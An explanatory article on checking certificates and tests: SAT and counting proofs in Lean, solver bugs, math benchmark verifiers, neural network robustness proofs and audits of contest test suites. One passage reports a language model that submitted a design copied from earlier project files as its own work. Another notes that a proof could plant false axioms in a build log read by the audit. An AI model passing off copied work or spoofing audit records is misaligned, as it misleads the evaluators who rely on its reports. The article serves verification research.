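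The checker confirms each new clause by unit propagation. It assumes the new clause is false, then repeatedly finds a clause with only one option still open and takes that option as true. When some clause has no option left, the assumption is impossible, so the new clause follows. The certificate for the meeting has two lines.

| New clause | Clauses to use | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
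| 5: a | 1, 2 | Assumes that Ann stays away. Clause 1 forces Bob to come. Clause 2 now has no option left. |
| 6: empty | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 says that Ann comes. Clause 3 forces Bob to come. Clause 4 now has no option left. |

Unit propagation could not have started from the four original clauses alone, because each leaves two options open. The solver had to find clause 5, and on a hard formula it may need days and millions of such clauses. Without clause 4, the last line would fail, because propagation would end with Ann and Bob both coming and every remaining clause satisfied.

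### DRAT, LRAT and verified checkers

DRAT is a widely used format for certificates of this kind. A DRAT file lists the clauses that the solver added and the ones it deleted, which the checker can then drop from memory. The format also allows some clauses that do not follow from the formula, as long as adding them cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. For example, a solver might introduce a new variable c to mean "Ann and Bob both come". The original clauses don't mention c, so they can't imply its definition, but any solution to them still works once c has the matching value.

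A DRAT file does not record which earlier clauses each step uses, so the checker has to search for them. LRAT adds this information as hints, which the checker follows instead of searching. In LRAT the example is written as "5 1 0 1 2 0" and "6 0 5 3 4 0". Each line gives the number of the new clause, its contents (1 stands for a), a zero, the hints in order, and another zero. A separate program can convert DRAT to LRAT, and nobody has to trust it, because a wrong hint only makes the check fail.

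LRAT checking is simple enough that researchers have proved entire checkers correct. *count-catcher* (Fichte and Szeider, 2026) describes one, cake_lpr, which is proved correct down to its machine code. Lean's standard library contains another. cake_lpr returns a verdict about a file, and someone still has to establish that the file expresses the intended problem. With Lean's checker, the result can be a theorem about a formula defined in Lean, and a further proof, which Fichte and Szeider call an encoding lemma, can connect that formula to the problem. Without this lemma, a typing error in one clause could change the formula, and a valid certificate would then apply to the wrong problem.

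### Certifying a count

A model counter reports only how many solutions a formula has, so its output doesn't show whether the search made an error. A DRAT proof can certify that a formula has no solutions, but it isn't enough to certify a count, because its steps may remove solutions as long as at least one remains.

The counting certificates that Fichte and Szeider use describe a circuit, which is an equivalent form of the formula whose solutions are easy to count. For example, the formula "a or b" is equivalent to the circuit "a, or else (not a, and b)". The first alternative makes a true and leaves b free, which gives two solutions. The second fixes both variables and gives one, so the total is three.

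| Check | What it establishes | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Every solution of the formula makes the circuit true | The circuit misses solutions |
| Reverse | Everything that makes the circuit true solves the formula | The circuit includes false solutions |
| Validity | The alternatives exclude each other, and parts joined by "and" share no variables | The count includes a solution twice |

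The circuit "a, or b" passes the forward and reverse checks, but the validity check rejects it because its alternatives overlap when both variables are true. Adding the two solutions for each alternative gives four instead of three.

Fichte and Szeider's tool, count-catcher, runs the three checks inside Lean and turns the count into a theorem. In their largest example, they prove that there are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8, which are 8-by-8 grids in which each of eight symbols occurs once in every row and column. The proof combines 737 certified counts, whose certificates take up 7.9 terabytes, and it took 90 hours of Lean time.

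Lean's kernel could not have checked certificates of that size. When the problem was to count the ways to cover a 4-by-4 board with dominoes, the kernel took 24 seconds to check the refutation, while compiled code took 16 milliseconds. On a 6-by-6 board, the kernel ran out of its 64 gigabytes of memory. For this reason, count-catcher uses native evaluation, so a grader that permits only the three standard axioms would reject all of these theorems.

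Fichte and Szeider also found faults in two existing checkers. cpog-check, an unverified C program, reported the wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates because it simplified fractions incorrectly. A one-line change fixed it. The verified checker, cpog-lean-check, got every count right, but its correctness proof depended on two unproved library lemmas. Fichte and Szeider proved them without changing the program.

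They tested their checker despite its proof of correctness, because a mistake in the Lean definition of "number of solutions" would carry over into the proof. For each condition, they built certificates that violated only that condition, and the checker rejected every one. They also ran it on more than twelve million generated and mutated certificates for formulas small enough to count the solutions by trying every combination. It accepted only certificates with the correct count. This test could have missed a fault that appears only in very large certificates, though the proof makes such a fault unlikely.

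### How much trust other solvers require

Vampire is an automatic theorem prover that assumes a conjecture is false and applies logical rules until it reaches a contradiction. It has around 200 rules, and a mistake in any of them could produce a false proof. Bodingbauer, Hajdu and colleagues (2026) extended Vampire so that it writes each step of a finished proof as a small Lean theorem.

One of their examples is a proof that multiplication is commutative in any group where every element is its own inverse. At one point Vampire has derived y(xy) = x and x(xy) = y for all x and y. Substituting y for x and xy for y in the second equation gives y(y(xy)) = xy. By the first equation, y(xy) is x, so yx = xy. Vampire passes its substitutions to Lean, so Lean can check the result without searching for them.

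| Form of the problem | Proofs Vampire found | Rebuilt in Lean | Timed out | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already split into clauses | 3,860 | 3,785 (98%) | 53 | 22 |
| Ordinary logical notation | 3,897 | 3,296 (85%) | 482 | 119 |

Bodingbauer and colleagues trace the 676 failures to very large Lean files, rules the translation does not yet support, translation bugs and time limits, so the failures do not show that Vampire's proofs were wrong. After a successful rebuild, Vampire's rules no longer have to be trusted, but Vampire also writes the final theorem statement in the Lean file, so an auditor has to compare that statement with the original problem. Some of the proofs also use a SAT solver for their last step, and Lean checks the solver's certificate with bv_decide, which relies on native evaluation.

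cvc5 shows what can happen when a tool relies on a solver's verdict. It is an SMT solver, which handles formulas that combine logic with arithmetic. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes an error that the company found while testing NAVe, its verifier for zero-knowledge programs. These programs let one party prove a fact to another without revealing the data behind it. NAVe asks cvc5 whether any input violates a safety property, and if cvc5 answers "unsatisfiable", the program counts as safe.

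TBTL reduced the error to the equation 2x + y = 4 modulo a 77-digit prime. One solution is x = 0 and y = 4, but cvc5 reported no solutions. It treated 2x + y as the usual way to write a two-bit number, whose largest value is 3, and ruled out 4 without checking that x and y were bits. The fix moved six lines of code so that this check came first, and the developers merged it on February 27, 2026.

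If cvc5 answers that a formula has a solution, a user can check the answer by substituting the values into the formula. If it answers that no solution exists, the user needs a certificate to check. For equations like this one, the certificate could be a calculation that combines them to give 0 = 1. No correct calculation of that kind exists for an equation that has a solution, so an independent check would have exposed the error whatever its cause.

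| Tool | Result | What it adds to the trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| cake_lpr | A verdict about a formula file | A model of how the processor behaves |
| count-catcher | A Lean theorem about a count | Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime |
| cpog-check | A number | The C program |
| Vampire with Lean | A Lean theorem | Lean's kernel, and its compiler for some proofs |
| cvc5, as NAVe used it | A verdict | The solver |

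Larger projects can combine several of these methods. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a processor and its software, designed by a group of AI agents that Hickey directed. Lean's kernel checked the step from the specification to parts of the circuit design. A SAT-based tool called Yosys then compared later versions of the design with earlier ones, because no general program existed for importing such circuits into Lean. In the version that Hickey submitted for manufacture on August 10, 2026, 288 of the 902 memory elements came from designs that Lean had checked. AI agents had written the hardware code for the other 614. An auditor who read only that Lean had verified the project would overestimate how much of it the kernel had checked.

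### Benchmark answers that a program can check

Some mathematical problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check, so a benchmark can use them even if nobody knows the answer. One example is finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 table of 1s and −1s in which every two rows are perpendicular. Checking a proposed table takes 222,778 comparisons, one for each pair of rows, and passing them all proves the table is correct. In August 2026, a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited it to three people and Claude.

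*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 problems, most of them unsolved. Some ask for an object like the Hadamard matrix or an improvement on a published record, and a program can check these answers conclusively. The largest group asks for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only approximate, such as the value of a difficult integral. The grader computes the value of the proposed formula and compares it with a reference value to 20 digits, or fewer if the reference is less precise.

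Agreement to 20 digits is strong evidence but not a proof. The formula

ln(640320³ + 744) / √163

agrees with π to 30 decimal places, yet it is not π. HorizonMath's numerical test would accept it as an exact formula for π. A shorter reference makes accidents more likely. If only eight digits are available, someone who tries about 100 million unrelated formulas should expect roughly one to match by chance. The prompt shows at most five digits of the target, which makes fitting a formula to it harder. But a system that can run code may be able to calculate more digits from the definition. Wang and colleagues call accepted formulas high-confidence conjectures until someone proves them.

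A submission could also pass by calculating the integral numerically instead of finding a formula. HorizonMath uses a language model to check for this and other forbidden methods, such as copying in a long decimal. The model's judgment is therefore part of the trusted base, even though the comparison of digits is exact.

FrontierMath: Open Problems has a separate verifier program for each problem. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that some verifiers give only strong numerical evidence. For example, if a problem required a fast way to factor large numbers, its verifier could test a method on particular numbers within a time limit. Passing that test would not prove that the method always works.

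Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of ℚ₂* asks for a finite list of generators and relations that describes an infinite group from number theory. The verifier accepted an answer from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and then one from GPT-5.5 Pro. In July, Epoch AI considered the answers probably correct but still had no proof. The exponents in an answer can contain an infinite amount of information, but the submission format records only their remainders after division by 85,667,662,080. Two mathematicians later published a full account, and Epoch AI now lists the problem as solved by AI.

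Verifiers can also reject correct answers. According to the *FrontierMath* changelog, Epoch AI withdrew two problems on July 31, 2026, because their verifiers would not detect correct solutions reliably enough. The changelog gives no further detail, but the tasks suggest where the difficulties lay.

Epoch AI's *Deciding Unknotting Number One* required an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be undone by letting the string pass through itself once. The verifier ran each submission on 300 knot diagrams, and the submission had to get all of them right within an hour, an average of 12 seconds per diagram. A correct algorithm would fail if it was too slow. Epoch AI acknowledged that a collection of special tricks might pass.

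Epoch AI's *Surface with a High Number of Singularities* asked for a certain kind of surface with at least eight singular points, which are points where the surface is not smooth. The prompt offered three constructions, A, B and C, and a submission had to use one of them, so a valid surface of any other form could not be entered. In June, Epoch AI noted that the verifier needed changes before it could handle construction C.

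Epoch AI tests its verifiers on related problems with known solutions and has people and AI models review the code. Testing on known solutions can reveal false rejects. An auditor should also submit near misses, such as a Hadamard matrix with one sign changed, to check for false accepts. If a problem permits several forms of answer, the tests should include at least one correct example of each.

Some tasks may ask for an object that does not exist, and a verifier of this kind cannot confirm that. Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% and probably less than 40% of its problems are unsolvable in the required form. Adamczewski and Bloom give this as one reason to ask for Lean proofs instead, since a system can then prove that a conjecture is false. The Open Problems team chose not to use Lean because it wanted to include problems that are hard to formalize and to measure mathematical ability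 separately from skill at formalization.

### Proving that a small change cannot alter an answer

A certificate can also concern the AI system itself. For example, a proof of robustness shows that a neural network gives the same answer for every input within a given distance of a particular input, whereas tests can only sample those inputs.

An example network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has a single hidden unit h = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂). It outputs "cat" if the score 3.5 − h is positive. At the input (0, 0), the score is 3.5. The claim is that the output remains "cat" if each number changes by at most 1.

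A verifier searches for a counterexample, an allowed input with a score of zero or less. It checks two cases. If the unit is off, h is 0 and the score is 3.5, so there is no counterexample. If the unit is on, 2x₁ + x₂ must be at least 3.5 for a counterexample to exist. The proof for this case is a list of weights for the inequalities.

| Inequality | Weight | After multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 1 | 2 | 2x₁ ≤ 2 |
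| x₂ ≤ 1 | 1 | x₂ ≤ 1 |
| −2x₁ − x₂ ≤ −3.5 | 1 | −2x₁ − x₂ ≤ −3.5 |
| Sum | | 0 ≤ −0.5 |

The sum is impossible, so the three inequalities have no common solution. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever linear inequalities contradict one another. The checker only has to multiply and add. A larger network needs more cases, up to 2ⁿ for n hidden units, but a verifier can skip the split for any unit it can show is always on or always off.

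The checker has to use exact arithmetic. Suppose the limits are x₁ ≤ 0.1 and x₂ ≤ 0.7, and a counterexample needs x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.8. The input (0.1, 0.7) is a counterexample. With weights of 1, the inequalities add up to 0 ≤ 0.1 + 0.7 − 0.8, or 0 ≤ 0, which is not a contradiction. But standard double-precision arithmetic gives about −1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ for 0.1 + 0.7 − 0.8. A checker that relied on this result would find a contradiction and accept a false claim of robustness.

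*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added certificates of this kind to Marabou, a widely used network verifier. Each final case in a proof has its own list of weights. In the experiments, the checker could not derive a contradiction from the weights in 77 of these cases, probably because of numerical errors in Marabou, although the overall verdicts were correct. The certificates also do not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before the proof begins. A mistake in preprocessing could change the claim being proved without making any later step fail.

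*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the checker that came with Marabou is a C++ program that itself uses floating-point arithmetic. The paper recommends writing checkers in functional programming languages, which allow exact arithmetic and a proof that the checker is sound. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) had already taken this approach. Its checker is written in Imandra, a language with a built-in theorem prover, and comes with a proof of the version of Farkas' lemma it relies on.

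In a comparison, the new Imandra checker and Marabou's own checker both accepted every robustness proof they received. This shows that the Imandra checker can read real proofs, but not that either checker rejects bad ones. An auditor could test whether they do by changing a proof's weights. With weights of 1, 1 and 1, the inequalities in the table add up to −x₁ ≤ −1.5, which is not a contradiction by itself, so the checker should reject the proof.

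### Proving a lower bound on accuracy

Robustness concerns the inputs near one example, but an evaluator usually wants to know how often a model is right over a whole set of inputs. If the set is finite, running the model on every input proves its exact accuracy, but sets quickly become too large for this. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten words.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) looks for shorter proofs that use knowledge of how a model works. It studies small single-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models, that learned to return the largest of several numbers. These networks give most of their attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof can use this pattern to cover many inputs at once, provided that it bounds how much the other numbers can affect the result.

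Suppose the model reads four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 16,777,216 possible inputs, and a proof shows that the model is right whenever every other number either equals the largest or is at least two below it. Exactly 63⁴ + 1 inputs meet this condition, so the model's accuracy is at least 93.9%. The proof could check each possible pair of largest and next-largest numbers, of which there are only 2,016. If the proof uses a cruder estimate of the disturbance and so requires a gap of five, the guaranteed accuracy falls to 77.2%. The model may still be right on every input, because the proof counts each case it cannot settle as an error.

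Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. A more faithful account of how the model worked improved the bound. The main obstacle to short proofs with tight bounds was what they call structureless noise, the small differences between the real weights and the simple pattern. A proof that doesn't account for the noise in detail has to allow for the worst case in every part of the network, and together these allowances weaken the bound.

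Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to networks that had learned to combine permutations of five objects. Their proof ran about three times as fast as trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not obtain a useful bound from earlier explanations of how such networks work. A compact proof therefore also tests an explanation, since a wrong explanation gives a poor bound.

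These networks have only one layer or one hidden layer, and the set of inputs and the right answer to each are easy to define. In a deeper network, every layer adds noise that the proof has to account for in the next layer. Proving how often a language model answers correctly also requires a formal definition of a correct answer.

### Errors around a correct certificate

Even if a certificate's mathematics is correct, the software around it can report more than the certificate proves. Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) found two such faults in their own project, described in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*. They use language models and classical search to design spacecraft controllers, each with a certificate. In one task, the certificate guarantees that a spacecraft will dock within N steps.

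The proof uses a quantity V that bounds how far the spacecraft is from its target state. If each step multiplies V by at most ρ, a number below 1, then after n steps V is at most ρⁿ times its starting value. N is the smallest n for which this bound is small enough. For example, if ρ is 0.5 and V has to fall from 1 to 0.001, N is 10, because 0.5⁹ is about 0.002 and 0.5¹⁰ is just under 0.001.

The software calculated N with logarithms in floating-point arithmetic. If the exact result is slightly more than a whole number, rounding can bring it down to that number, making N one step too small. AI reviewers instructed to attack the system found a case with ρ = 0.99996 in which the software gave 10,000 and the correct bound was 10,001. Jain and colleagues now recompute every reported bound in exact arithmetic. None of the bounds they had already reported changed.

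The reviewers also found that a submitted proof could put a false list of axioms in the build log, where the audit would read it. A separate program now collects the axioms directly from the compiled proof.

Exact arithmetic need not slow down the search. For the task of controlling a spacecraft's orientation, Jain and colleagues searched with fast floating-point checks, then rechecked the best design from each run with exact arithmetic, and all 158 passed. But the search does need to look for certificates from the start. In one experiment, they tried to find certificates for 9,399 controllers from a search that had not looked for them, and succeeded for only two.

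A certificate also holds only for the equations in its statement. The docking and pursuit proofs use a simple approximation of how a spacecraft moves during each one-second step. Jain and colleagues rechecked 24 designs with more accurate equations, and all still had valid certificates. However, the ranking of the pursuit designs had depended on the approximation. With the more accurate equations, the guaranteed distance from the target grew by a factor of 2.9 to 4.7 for the six designs that had looked best, and by a factor of at most 1.55 for the other six.

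In an early trial, a language model found the best design from a previous run in the project's files and submitted it as its own. The checker correctly accepted it because the certificate was valid. After Jain and colleagues hid the files, the same trial produced a bound 2.6 times worse. They excluded the first result and gave later runs access only to files on an approved list.

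## Checking that each generated test is right

Most AI-written programs come without a proof or certificate, so a grader has to run them on tests, and those tests need checking too. Much of the research on checking tests uses programming contests. Contest problem statements specify which inputs a program may receive, and thousands of people have submitted programs for the same tasks, so an auditor has many solutions to compare.

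### Three conditions for a test

One common contest task is to put jobs in order. The input lists the jobs and some rules of the form "A before B". According to the problem statement, the rules never form a cycle, and any order that obeys them all is correct. The table shows what a test for this task must satisfy and how it can fail.

| Condition | A test that breaks it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The task allows the input | Rules: A before B, B before A | No valid order exists, so a correct program may crash or print anything |
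| The expected output is correct | Rule: A before B. Expected: B, A | The test fails every correct program |
| The test demands nothing that the task did not ask for | Rules: A before B, A before C. Expected: exactly A, B, C | The test fails a correct program that prints A, C, B |

A test input is illegal if it violates the constraints in the problem statement. In an example from *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026), a test contained a 0 although the task allowed only numbers from 1 to 10¹⁸. Illegal inputs often cause tests to reject correct programs, but they can also make a test suite look stronger than it is. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed the illegal inputs from the tests for 1,000 contest problems. The share of wrong programs that the tests rejected then fell from 82.18% to 82.08%, because a few wrong programs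 had failed only on illegal inputs.

In programming contests, overly strict tests usually accept only one of several right answers or require more decimal places than the task does. In benchmarks built from real software projects, such as the SWE-bench family, tests may also require a function name or an error message that the task never mentions. For each thing a test compares, an auditor can look for the sentence in the task that requires it. They can also run several correct programs on the same input. If the outputs differ, the task probably allows more than one answer.

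### Tests written after the code

Knowing what a program should output is often harder than producing an input for it. Software testers call this the oracle problem. It gets worse when whoever writes a test works from the program being tested.

Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more and otherwise charges $5, but the programmer has written "more than 50" in the code. A model that writes tests by reading this code may record $5 as the expected delivery charge for an order of exactly $50, because that is what the code charges. The faulty program will pass this test, and a corrected version will fail it.

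*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, describes this risk and a common clean-up step that makes it worse. Developers often discard generated tests that fail on the current program because they assume the test is wrong. If the program is wrong, this removes the tests that expose the bug.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (July 2026) measured the effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models write programs for the tasks in three Python benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. They kept programs that ran but gave some wrong outputs, and dropped those that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, because such faults are easy to find. If several faulty programs remained for a task, they chose the one that failed the fewest tests.

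The models then wrote tests for these faulty programs. A fault counted as detected only if some test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's reference solution, so a test with a wrong expected output did not count. In one arrangement, the model wrote the tests in the same conversation as the program, as when someone asks a coding assistant for a function and then for tests. In another, it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone. Tests written from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the code.

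Konstantinou and colleagues also tried a new conversation that contained both the description and the faulty code. The table gives the drop in detection, in percentage points, compared with the description alone.

| Model | Description and code in a new conversation | Same conversation as the code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
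| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 7.9 |

Once a model had seen the code, the description made little difference. Tests written from both detected only 1.9 points more than tests written from the code alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Models prompted to summarize the code first, reason step by step or check their own tests still did 13 to 16 points worse on average than models that had seen only the description. On one benchmark, even tests written from deliberately vague descriptions without code did better than tests written from full descriptions with code.

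Neither the number of tests nor how often they triggered the faulty behavior explains the gap. When Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the code and checked its own work, it wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description, but caught fewer faults. In many cases, tests written from the description triggered the faulty behavior less often than the others but detected it more often. A test that triggers a fault without detecting it usually has a wrong expected output, so the results suggest that the models copied the code's mistakes into their expected outputs. Konstantinou and colleagues did not check those outputs directly.

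The experiment included only programs with hard-to-find faults, so the figures of 14% and 25% don't describe ordinary use. The tasks were also short, and none of the models was among the strongest available in 2026. The comparison is still informative because both arrangements used the same faulty programs. An evaluator who has a model write tests should therefore start a new conversation and leave the code out. Even then, the tests missed three out of four faults, and a model that misreads a task once may misread it again.

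### Voting on the expected output

Expected outputs can also come from programs that different people wrote for the same task. In one example from Chu and colleagues' review, researchers ran generated tests on two related libraries for handling data files and treated a failure in only one as a possible bug. They reported 59 bugs, and the developers confirmed 47.

When two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, unless the task allows several answers. With more programs, an evaluator can take a vote. Suppose each of eight programs gives a wrong output on 5% of inputs, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least five of the eight are wrong on a given input is

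C(8,5)·0.05⁵·0.95³ + C(8,6)·0.05⁶·0.95² + C(8,7)·0.05⁷·0.95 + 0.05⁸,

where C(8,k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from eight. This is about 1 in 65,000. Like proof checkers, though, programmers don't err independently. If 1% of inputs contain a trap that catches most people, the majority will be wrong on about 1% of inputs, and adding more voters won't help.

### From a disagreement to a certified failure

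Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, combined voting with several other checks. They looked for wrong programs among those that AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, had accepted after running its official tests. For each of 106 problems, they took the first 200 accepted C++ programs that compiled, or all of them if there were fewer, for a total of 20,375.

1. A coding agent reads the task statement and one accepted solution, then writes up to 50 test inputs. It does not see the official tests, the official verdicts or the programs under audit, so it cannot aim at a known bug.
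2. Eight accepted solutions run on each input, and the majority output becomes the expected output. The solution that the agent saw is one of the eight, but it has only one vote. An audited program fails if its output differs from the majority or if it crashes.
3. If the majority output is in dispute, a larger group of accepted programs votes, or a brute-force program settles the matter. A brute-force program tries every possibility. It is too slow for the contest but simple enough that mistakes are less likely.
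4. An input validator decides whether the task allows the input. A language model writes the validator from the statement alone, without seeing the inputs that made programs fail. Before use, the validator must accept every official test input and reject an empty one.
5. The program under audit runs again three times on a fixed Linux machine. The failure counts only if it is the same each time.

One of the failures was on a task to find the length of the longest piece of text that occurs twice in a string without overlapping itself. The agent tried the string "aa". The expected output was 1, because the letter "a" occurs twice, but an accepted program printed 0. The program compared positions in a table and did not update the longest match while it filled in the first row. On longer strings, a match in a later row would usually hide the mistake.

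Another task is to count the ways to paint a row of blocks when only a limited number of neighboring pairs may share a color. With three blocks, two colors and a limit of two matching pairs, every painting is allowed, so the answer is 2³ = 8. An accepted program crashed on this input because it wrote one place past the end of a table, an error that occurs only when the limit is as high as the task permits.

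### From 746 flags to 589 wrong programs

The main results come from one agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4. The table shows how many of its findings survived.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None: failed Codex's tests, with no wrong output or crash on the official ones | | 746 |
| The official tests had caught the program for being too slow | 10 | 736 |
| The failure did not recur | 7 | 729 |
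| A larger vote supported the program | 125 | 604 |
| The outputs differed only by rounding | 15 | 589 |

The 589 programs are 2.9% of the sample. Of these, 545 give a wrong output and 44 crash. They are spread over 74 of the 106 problems, and few are copies of one another. The percentage applies only to this sample, because the first 200 accepted programs may differ from later ones.

The 15 rounding cases broke the third condition because the harness compared outputs exactly, while the tasks accept an answer that is close enough. The count of wrong programs excludes programs that take too long, because a slow program may fail on one machine and pass on another, and nobody can recover how slow a solution the problem's author meant to allow.

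The larger vote mattered most. In one problem, 123 accepted programs contradicted the expected outputs from the eight solutions. A vote of all 200 sampled programs went against the eight, and Xie and colleagues withdrew all 123 findings. Keeping them would have raised the total by a fifth. Every correct program fails a test whose expected output is wrong, so an auditor should start with the tests that the most programs fail. But if most accepted programs share a bug, the larger vote will wrongly clear them all.

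Xie and colleagues also counted how many of the 589 findings they would have kept with fewer voters. One voter would have kept 92.5%, and three would have kept all of them. The researchers conclude that eight voters are more than necessary. But the comparison includes only findings that had already passed every check, so it measures how many true findings a smaller group would lose, not how many false ones it would add. In one problem, even eight voters added 123 false findings.

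The other four agents found between 514 and 597 wrong programs each. Together, the five found 906, including 317 that Codex had missed. The validators removed another 1,094 candidates because every input that made them fail was illegal. None of Codex's 589 was removed.

In a separate part of the study, Xie and colleagues ran the validators on the agents' tests and found that only 0.08% to 3.79% of each agent's inputs were illegal. But one illegal input can make many correct programs fail. Some of the 1,094 may also be wrong on legal inputs that nobody tried, so 906 is a minimum for the sample.

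Two further checks support the count. A model wrote new solutions for the tasks without seeing the expected outputs, and their outputs matched the expected output for every wrong-output finding among Codex's 589 findings. One researcher also examined 203 of the 906 findings by hand and overturned none, which limits how common errors can be.

### What the chain leaves on trust

Voters can share an error, and the programs that check them can have the same error. For one AtCoder problem, the model's recheck solution was based on the same misreading of the statement as the faulty submissions. Xie and colleagues would have judged those submissions correct if they had relied on that solution alone. A brute-force check on small inputs showed that the solution was wrong.

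A majority vote among programs written by language models can replace a correct expected output with a wrong one. In a second experiment, on recent problems from the contest site Codeforces, Xie and colleagues took expected outputs from up to three accepted human-written solutions and compared them with the answers of a panel of model-written programs, all of which had passed the sample tests. On 15 of 1,795 inputs, a different answer received more of the panel's votes than the human one. According to the researchers, the human answer was right in all 15 cases. Brute force confirmed 13 of them, all from one problem, but the other two inputs were too large to check this way. The wrong answers received more votes because several model-written programs had made the same mistake.

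The validators are also machine-written. Accepting the official inputs shows that they aren't too strict for those inputs, but rejecting an empty input barely tests whether they are too loose. Xie and colleagues therefore had a model from a different family write illegal inputs without seeing the validators.

| Kind of illegal input | Problems | Inputs | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken format, such as missing or extra text | 25 | 354 | 0 |
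| Correct format but forbidden content, such as a circle in a graph that must have none | 18 | 62 | 0 |

The 62 inputs with forbidden content are the more demanding test, but they cover only 18 problems. One researcher also compared the validators with the task statements and found no errors, but nobody repeated this review independently. If a statement is ambiguous, the validator enforces only one reading.

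Xie and colleagues note that an overly strict validator can only lower their count. That holds when the goal is to prove particular programs wrong. In a test suite for grading, however, an overly strict validator can cause false accepts by removing legal inputs that would have caught wrong programs.

The chain also doesn't cover tasks with several right answers. Xie and colleagues excluded these from the start because accepted solutions may give different outputs that are all correct. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about a quarter of Codeforces problems have more than one right answer. Many tasks outside contests do too.

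Finally, the method needs accepted solutions, which a newly written task doesn't have. ConVerTest, a method from Chu and colleagues, works without them. It has a model write many candidate programs and tests, then runs every test on every program. It groups programs that pass the same tests and favors groups that are large and pass many tests. A program from the best group then serves as the reference for filtering the tests. On two benchmarks, this step raised the share of valid tests by 7 to 39 percentage points. But a model writes the candidates, so a mistake most of them share will survive the filter, as it would have with the panel on Codeforces.

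### Validators and checkers in CodeContests+ and later systems

Contest organizers routinely used input validators long before language models, but the builders of AI datasets often did not. Many tests in CodeContests, a 2022 dataset, were made by randomly changing existing inputs, a method that easily produces inputs that violate the constraints in the problem statement. When Wang and colleagues had a model write validators for these problems, only 67.1% of 1.18 million generated tests passed. They also ran the tests for 10,166 problems on programs already judged correct or incorrect. For more than 4,000 of these problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. The main causes were invalid inputs and requiring an exact match to one expected output when several answers were right.

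CodeContests+ replaced those tests. One agent writes a generator, a program that produces test inputs, and another writes a validator from the problem statement. If an input fails validation, the first agent receives the error message and revises the generator. A solution known to be correct then supplies the expected outputs. A generator can produce inputs too long for a model to write out directly, such as a graph with a million points.

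Wang and colleagues check each validator on the sample inputs in the task statement. This catches a validator that rejects legal input, but not one that omits a restriction, because the sample inputs obey every restriction. They acknowledge that they have no automatic check for omitted restrictions.

All the tests in CodeContests+ pass its own validators, but this is weak evidence that the validators are correct. Shi and colleagues built stricter validators for 2,000 of the problems and found that 99.66% of the CodeContests+ tests were legal, leaving about 1 in 300 that were not. Under the same validators, 97.32% of the tests in the HardTests dataset passed, compared with 81.84% in TACO and 71.41% in the original CodeContests.

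Shi and colleagues improve a validator by having a model search for illegal inputs that the validator accepts and legal inputs that it rejects. Whenever the model finds either kind, it rewrites the validator. The process ends after several failed attempts in a row. This method exposed both kinds of error in the CodeContests+ validators.

| Codeforces problem | The statement allows | The validator allowed | Consequence |
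|---|---|---|---|
| Memory Management | Block sizes 2ᵇ, with b from 0 to 29 | b of at least 1 | No test could include a block of size 1, so a program that mishandles it could pass |
| Party | At most 100,000 pairs of friends | Every possible pair among 2,000 people, nearly 2 million | A correct program could run out of time |

Tasks with several right answers need a checker, a program that tests properties of the output, as in the sorting example. For the job-ordering task, the checker confirms that every job appears once and that the order obeys each rule. Storing every right answer is impractical, since even ten jobs with no rules have 3,628,800 valid orders. For decimal answers, the checker accepts any output within a stated error, which would have avoided the 15 rounding cases on AtCoder.

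Checkers can also be too strict or too loose. One Codeforces task asks for a phone number in groups of two or three digits separated by hyphens. The CodeContests+ checker deleted spaces before checking the groups, so it would accept "1 2-34" for 1234. Shi and colleagues test checkers with wrong outputs that look right and with right outputs that differ from the stored answer. A second model has to confirm each example before they use it to change the checker, because an incorrect example would make the checker worse.

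| | CodeContests+ | CodeHacker | Test-suite auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the expected output | One correct solution | One correct solution | Majority of eight accepted solutions |
| Check on the validator | Sample inputs | Attacks in both directions, then human review | Official inputs, an empty input and, later, 416 illegal inputs |
| Tasks with several right answers | A checker | A checker, also attacked | Left out |

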